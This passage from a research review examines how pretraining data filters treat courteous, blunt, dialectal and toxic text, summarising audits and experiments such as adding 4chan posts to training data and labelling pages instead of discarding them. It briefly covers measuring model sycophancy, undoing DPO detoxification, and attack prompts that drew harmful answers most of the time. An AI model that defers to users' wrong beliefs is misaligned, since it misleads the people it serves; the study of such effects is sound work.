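(courteous score − blunt score) after tuning − (courteous score − blunt score) before tuning

Suppose the difference between a page's courteous and blunt scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 at both checkpoints. If the differences at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5 across pages, the change in the difference between checkpoints also has a standard deviation of 0.8, and about 500 pages give researchers an 80% chance of detecting an average change of 0.1 points. If the differences are uncorrelated, researchers need about 1,000 pages for the same chance.

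A larger tone bonus after tuning doesn't necessarily make the rankings worse, because tuning might simply make the model use more of the scale. If the bonus for courtesy rose from 0.1 to 0.2 while the bonus for accuracy rose from 0.4 to 0.8, a courteous wrong page would be no more likely to outrank a blunt correct one. The researchers should therefore also report the ratio of the courtesy bonus to the accuracy bonus, which in this example is 0.25 both before and after tuning.

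Researchers could test whether courtesy in the preference data makes the tone bonus grow by tuning two copies of the earlier checkpoint, one on ordinary preference pairs and the other on pairs in which both answers are equally courteous. If the bonus grew only with the ordinary pairs, courtesy would very likely be the cause. The experiment would also not depend on one developer's preference data, which may contain little courtesy to learn from.

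Measuring the effect on a corpus would require a larger test. Each checkpoint would label a few hundred thousand random pages, a small classifier would be trained on each set of labels, and each classifier would select the same fraction of a crawl. The researchers could then count how many pages the selections share and pretrain small models on each selection. If two selections share 90% of their pages, the models will probably be too similar to tell apart. Training only on pages that one classifier kept and the other rejected would make any effect easier to see, but would exaggerate the effect on a real corpus.

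Five training runs on each of four selections would take about 4,000 GPU-hours with models the size of *QuRating*'s. At least one comparison should also use a larger model, since Sachdeva and colleagues found that the best rater depended on the size of the model being trained.

The researchers should test the trained models on a science exam such as ARC, and also for truthfulness and sycophancy. The truthfulness test would be informative only if some of the contested pages covered the subjects of its questions. To measure sycophancy, the researchers could compare the probability the model assigns to the correct answer when it sees the question alone with the probability after a user has stated the wrong answer as a belief. A larger drop would indicate more sycophancy. This test works on a model straight from pretraining, so it doesn't require another round of preference tuning, which could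 itself add the bias that the experiment is meant to trace.

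## What the filters discard, and what removing rude text does to a model

Nobody seems to have counted the pages that a model keeps before preference tuning but rejects afterwards. However, several groups have audited other filters by running them on text for which they had some information about the authors or sources. Others have deliberately deleted offensive text from training data and measured what the trained model lost.

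### School newspapers and the GPT-3 filter

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known audit, though it examines a filter that doesn't use a language model's ratings. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had described for GPT-3, which is trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from other crawled web text. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and matched the schools with census data.

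The classifier gives each article a probability of being high quality. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the 2016 election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Articles twice as long scored 9 points higher, and those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower.

The pronoun result is the closest this audit comes to measuring manner. Both invented pages about the seasons address the reader as "you", so both would probably score lower, as expected from a filter that favours text like Wikipedia's.

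Articles from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored higher, though each difference was small. With other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values was associated with a one-point higher score. Together, the features of schools and their areas explained 14% of the variation in schools' average scores.

### Reliable and unreliable news

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether the filter favours accurate text, a test that audits rarely include. They scored 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one. The two sets of scores had nearly the same distribution (Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, p = 0.085).

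A p-value above 0.05 can simply mean that a sample is too small, but this sample is large. The test looks for the largest gap, at any threshold, between the shares of the two groups that fall below it. With samples of *n* and *m* articles, the gap *D* and the p-value are related by

p ≈ 2 · exp( −2 · D² · nm / (n + m) )

Putting in the numbers gives a *D* of about 0.02. At any threshold, the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that pass the filter would therefore differ by at most about two percentage points. If the filter passed 50% of the reliable articles and 48% of the others, a collection that was half reliable would become 51% reliable. A two-point gap could matter much only at a very strict threshold, where few articles pass.

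The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet may still report a football score correctly. Professional news is also hard for a classifier that uses only wording, since unreliable outlets can imitate the style of reliable ones. A language model that knows about the events might do better. None of the audits described below repeats this test with a language model's quality scores, although it would need only a list of outlets and a few thousand ratings.

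The filter also agreed poorly with other human standards. Its scores had a correlation of 0.12 with examiners' marks on 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test. The essay question predicted the filter's scores much better than the marks did. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored higher than essays on whether to travel in a group, which tend to draw on personal experience. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

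### Home inspectors and hypnotherapists

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended this kind of audit from school newspapers to 10.3 million websites. They extracted the topic, location and author's occupation from each site's "about" page, then ran ten filters, none of which used a tuned rater, on another page from the same site. Six were quality filters, including a replica of GPT-3's filter and the Gopher rules, and four identified English.

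The reference sets largely determined which topics the filters kept. When Lucy and colleagues discarded the 10% of pages that a Wikipedia classifier scored lowest, they lost 22% of pages from sites about cleaning services. With the GPT-3 replica, they lost 33% of home inspectors' pages. When they kept only the top 10%, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. Even if a home inspector's page about damp is accurate, useful and plainly written, the filter would discard it because few pages in its reference set resemble it.

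The Gopher rules, which check things like length and repetition, removed 16% of hypnotherapists' pages and 38% of illustrators'. Hypnotherapists presumably write more ordinary prose, while an illustrator's page may consist mostly of pictures and captions. The lower removal rate is not evidence that hypnotherapy works.

Lucy and colleagues found that individuals' pages did better than organisations' pages under all the filters, and under nearly all of them even when the topic was the same. This goes against the idea that filters mainly reward polished, professional text. The researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors, but organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive.

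### An audit that includes language-model ratings

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to the concern about raters, because some of its 16 filters are built on language-model ratings. The paper is about African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in which a speaker might say "he be driving" to mean that he drives habitually.

They used a classifier to find documents in this variety in 12 corpora. It identified 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, about a thirtieth of the share. Some of what disappeared was junk, which a filter is meant to remove. When three native speakers checked documents that the classifier had found in C4, they saw features of the variety in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Of the C4 texts that did have such features, the annotators thought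 that 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and most of those did not seem to have a human author.

In a separate test, Deas and colleagues ran the filters on 235,490 web texts in African American Language and an equal number in the mainstream English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the 16 filters scored the African American texts lower. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers with Wikipedia in their reference sets, so at most one rating-based filter was an exception.

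The texts differed in more than dialect. The mainstream ones were about 50% longer on average, and the African American ones probably included more song lyrics. To isolate the effect of dialect, researchers would have to write the same content in both dialects.

A filter that discards dialect isn't necessarily selecting for politeness, since dialect is different from rudeness. Toxicity and language filters, which involve no preference-tuned rater, also scored the African American texts lower, so a rater's low scores for those texts needn't come from its tuning.

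### What toxicity filters catch

Some filters are designed to remove offensive text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four of them on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or origin. Two of the filters are word lists and two are small classifiers, and none rates quality.

Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's list of obscene words caught 61.4% of those mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. It caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Because the list ignores context, it can't separate pornography from sex education.

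Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said they would keep 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged. The filters' error rate on ordinary pages is probably lower, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed. The students also agreed with each other only moderately (kappa of 0.46).

Text can be judged offensive even when its tone is not rude. A toxicity classifier used for the Dolma corpus flagged a practical, unemotional sentence explaining how to scrape a wart to examine the blood clots inside. All four filters passed an escort's advertisement addressed to a "courteous, respectful man", although annotators wanted to remove it.

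Some developers rely on quality filters to remove toxic text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, says that its developers applied no toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu because they considered the educational prompt selective enough. That is plausible for a rubric about teaching children, but *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of filtering strategies, found that quality filters in general do not necessarily remove harmful text.

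### Removing toxic text on purpose

A politeness filter would remove some text deliberately and some by accident. To estimate how much this would harm a model, it helps to distinguish bluntness, rudeness and toxicity. The second page about the seasons is blunt when it begins "No, it isn't distance" and rude when it adds "which you could have looked up", but it isn't toxic. Nearly all the experiments concern toxic text, so they measure the harm from removing slurs and threats more directly than the harm from removing curt corrections.

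Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 from which they had removed toxic documents. They scored toxicity with Perspective, a tool trained on people's labels of forum comments. After pretraining, they fine-tuned and tested each model on question answering. The table gives the average change relative to the model trained on all of C4.

| What the filter removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in question answering |
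|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| The least toxic documents | 92% | +1.7% |
| The lowest-quality documents, by resemblance to reference text | 73% | +1.2% |

Removing the most extreme 2% did no measurable harm, but stricter filters did progressively more harm. The strictest setting, which is probably the closest to a politeness filter, discarded 39% of C4, a corpus of mostly ordinary web pages, so much of the discarded text is unlikely to have been abuse. Toxic documents in C4 were about two and a half times as long as those with low scores, and one bad passage may be enough to make a long page fail.

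Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have done worse simply because they had less training text. The quality filter in the last row is some evidence against that, since it removed slightly more text than the toxicity filter at 0.5 and still improved the results. But the text it removed was the least like books and Wikipedia, and may have been of little use for training. Removing the same amount of text at random would have been a better comparison. The researchers also trained each model only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

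Models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity generated less toxic language but were also worse at recognising it. Models trained with the inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents, recognised it best on every test. Developers building a moderation tool should therefore keep toxic text, though those building a children's tutor might prefer to discard it.

Filtering for quality also made the models generate more toxic text, and documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low ones. This is partly because books contain careful prose along with swearing and sex. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of another corpus, the Pile, the model's score for generating toxic text fell by 6.2%, but its question-answering score fell by 2.7%.

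### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a separate group from those behind DataComp-LM and CuraWeb, added abusive text to the training data instead of removing it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, they trained versions of Olmo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up as much as a quarter of the total. The amount of C4 stayed constant, so adding the posts did not reduce the clean text in any model's training data.

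They expected the added text to make toxicity easier to control later. A model represents features of text as directions in the space of its internal activations, and when it has more features than dimensions, the directions must overlap. With *v* as a direction of length 1, they define

entanglement of feature *i* = the largest value of | vᵢ · vⱼ | over all other features *j*

The value is 0 when a feature has its own direction and 1 when it shares one with another feature. In a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and adding examples of it made it less entangled. If the same happens with toxicity, a model trained on little toxic text can't suppress toxicity without disturbing other features.

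In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers that read the model's activations detected toxic text better after training with 4chan, but only by about one percentage point on average. The training had a much larger effect on how well the model's toxicity could be controlled later. Li and colleagues tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including instructions in the prompt, fine-tuning on example conversations, preference tuning with DPO, and steering, which shifts the model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. They then scored the output with Perspective on two sets of prompts, where lower scores are better.

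| Later treatment | ToxiGen prompts, C4 only | ToxiGen prompts, with 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
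| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without treatment, the model trained on both C4 and 4chan was clearly more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone. With any of the treatments, it was the less toxic of the two on both tests. DPO hardly changed the output of the C4-only model, but it cut the other model's toxicity by almost half on one test and by more than two thirds on the other. Preference tuning evidently worked better on a model that had been trained on more of the kind of text it was supposed to avoid.

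The steering results are less impressive than they look, because strong steering also damages the model. It raised the 4chan model's perplexity on ordinary web text from about 14 to 25, while the C4 model's rose to only 18. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the C4 model, so comparing those two settings is fairer. In that comparison, the 4chan model did better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8, where lower is better) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result doesn't have this problem, since the two tuned models predicted ordinary text about equally well.

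With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose again at higher shares. Li and colleagues warn that developers would have to find the right share for their own models, and a share that suits a small model trained on 20 billion tokens may not suit one trained on trillions.

These results don't show that a model needs blunt text. 4chan posts differ from curt corrections in subject, vocabulary and intent, and the experiment measured toxicity, not the model's knowledge of the world. The argument about representation could still apply to tone. If a model's training data contains very few blunt explanations, developers may have trouble getting it to contradict users plainly without also making it hostile. Repeating the experiment with blunt but civil text in place of 4chan could test this.

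### The case for removal

There are still good reasons to remove toxic text. Many people use base models unmodified, and the unmodified model trained on C4 alone was less toxic on both tests. Filtering also happens once, before training, and its benefit doesn't depend on every later user steering or tuning the model correctly. A developer who doesn't plan to use steering or preference tuning would have little reason to add 4chan.

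Reductions in toxicity made after pretraining may also be fragile. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make GPT2-medium, a small older model, less toxic. They found that the model kept the capabilities behind its toxic output but bypassed them. A simple change restored the old behaviour. Anyone can attempt the same on a model with public weights, though there is less to restore if the model never saw the toxic text.

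Removing toxic text doesn't guarantee safety. Li and colleagues attacked their models with 200 prompts optimised to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80% of the time on the model trained only on C4 and 82% on the one trained with 10% 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%, a gap small enough to be chance. The test provides no evidence that leaving out 4chan made the model harder to attack.

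The argument for removal is also about abusive text. It supports discarding the worst few per cent of a crawl, which Longpre and colleagues found did almost no harm. It is a much weaker reason to discard a programmer's impatient but correct answer, since that page would add little to a model's toxicity.

### Keeping the text and labelling it

Developers can also keep low-scoring text and tell the model what it is. If *s(x)* is the score of a text *x* and *c* is a threshold, filtering trains the model to maximise

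Σ log p(x), over the texts with s(x) ≥ c

whereas training with labels maximises

Σ log p( x | label of x ), over all the texts

The label can be a short marker for "good" or "bad" in front of the text. When people use the model, they put the "good" marker in the prompt, and the model produces text like the good examples, though its training also included the bad ones.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared labelling, filtering and several other methods of reducing toxic text, leaks of personal information and badly formatted code in the output of models with 124 million parameters. Labelling gave the best balance between avoiding undesirable output and keeping the model capable. It reduced such output by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining, and the models did about as well on downstream tasks. It also worked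 better than ordinary pretraining followed by tuning on the same kind of feedback. This supports acting during pretraining, which developers can do by labelling the text instead of discarding it.

Two related methods add toxicity labels to the training text in plain language. MEDA adds the Perspective score as a number, and INST adds a sentence that says whether the text is toxic. In Li and colleagues' tests on Olmo-1B, MEDA reduced toxicity on ToxiGen from 41.4 to 22.0, and INST reduced it to 19.0. The improvement on RealToxicityPrompts was slight, from 31.2 to 28.3 with MEDA and 30.1 with INST. Both methods also made the model a little worse at predicting ordinary web text, which Li and colleagues attribute to the artificial strings in the training data. Weak steering of the model trained with 10% 4chan data reduced toxicity more on both tests and harmed web-text prediction less. But the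 labelled models seem to have been trained on C4 alone, which contains little toxic text, so the comparison doesn't show how labelling would perform on a more toxic corpus.

A developer worried about polite raters could prefer to label pages with quality scores instead of filtering them out. A blunt, accurate page then stays in the corpus even if the rater scores it too low.

The rater's errors can still affect a model trained on labelled pages. If the rater scores pages higher for being courteous, more of those pages will be labelled "good", and a model prompted with that label will tend to write like them. It may also be less likely to use what it learned from pages labelled "bad", including accurate ones. Separate labels for tone and content would reduce this risk, provided the rater can judge them separately. A developer could check by asking the trained model for facts that appeared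 only on blunt pages, once with the label for blunt text in the prompt and once with the label for courteous text. If the model answered correctly only with the blunt label, keeping those pages would have done little for users whose prompts always include the courteous one.
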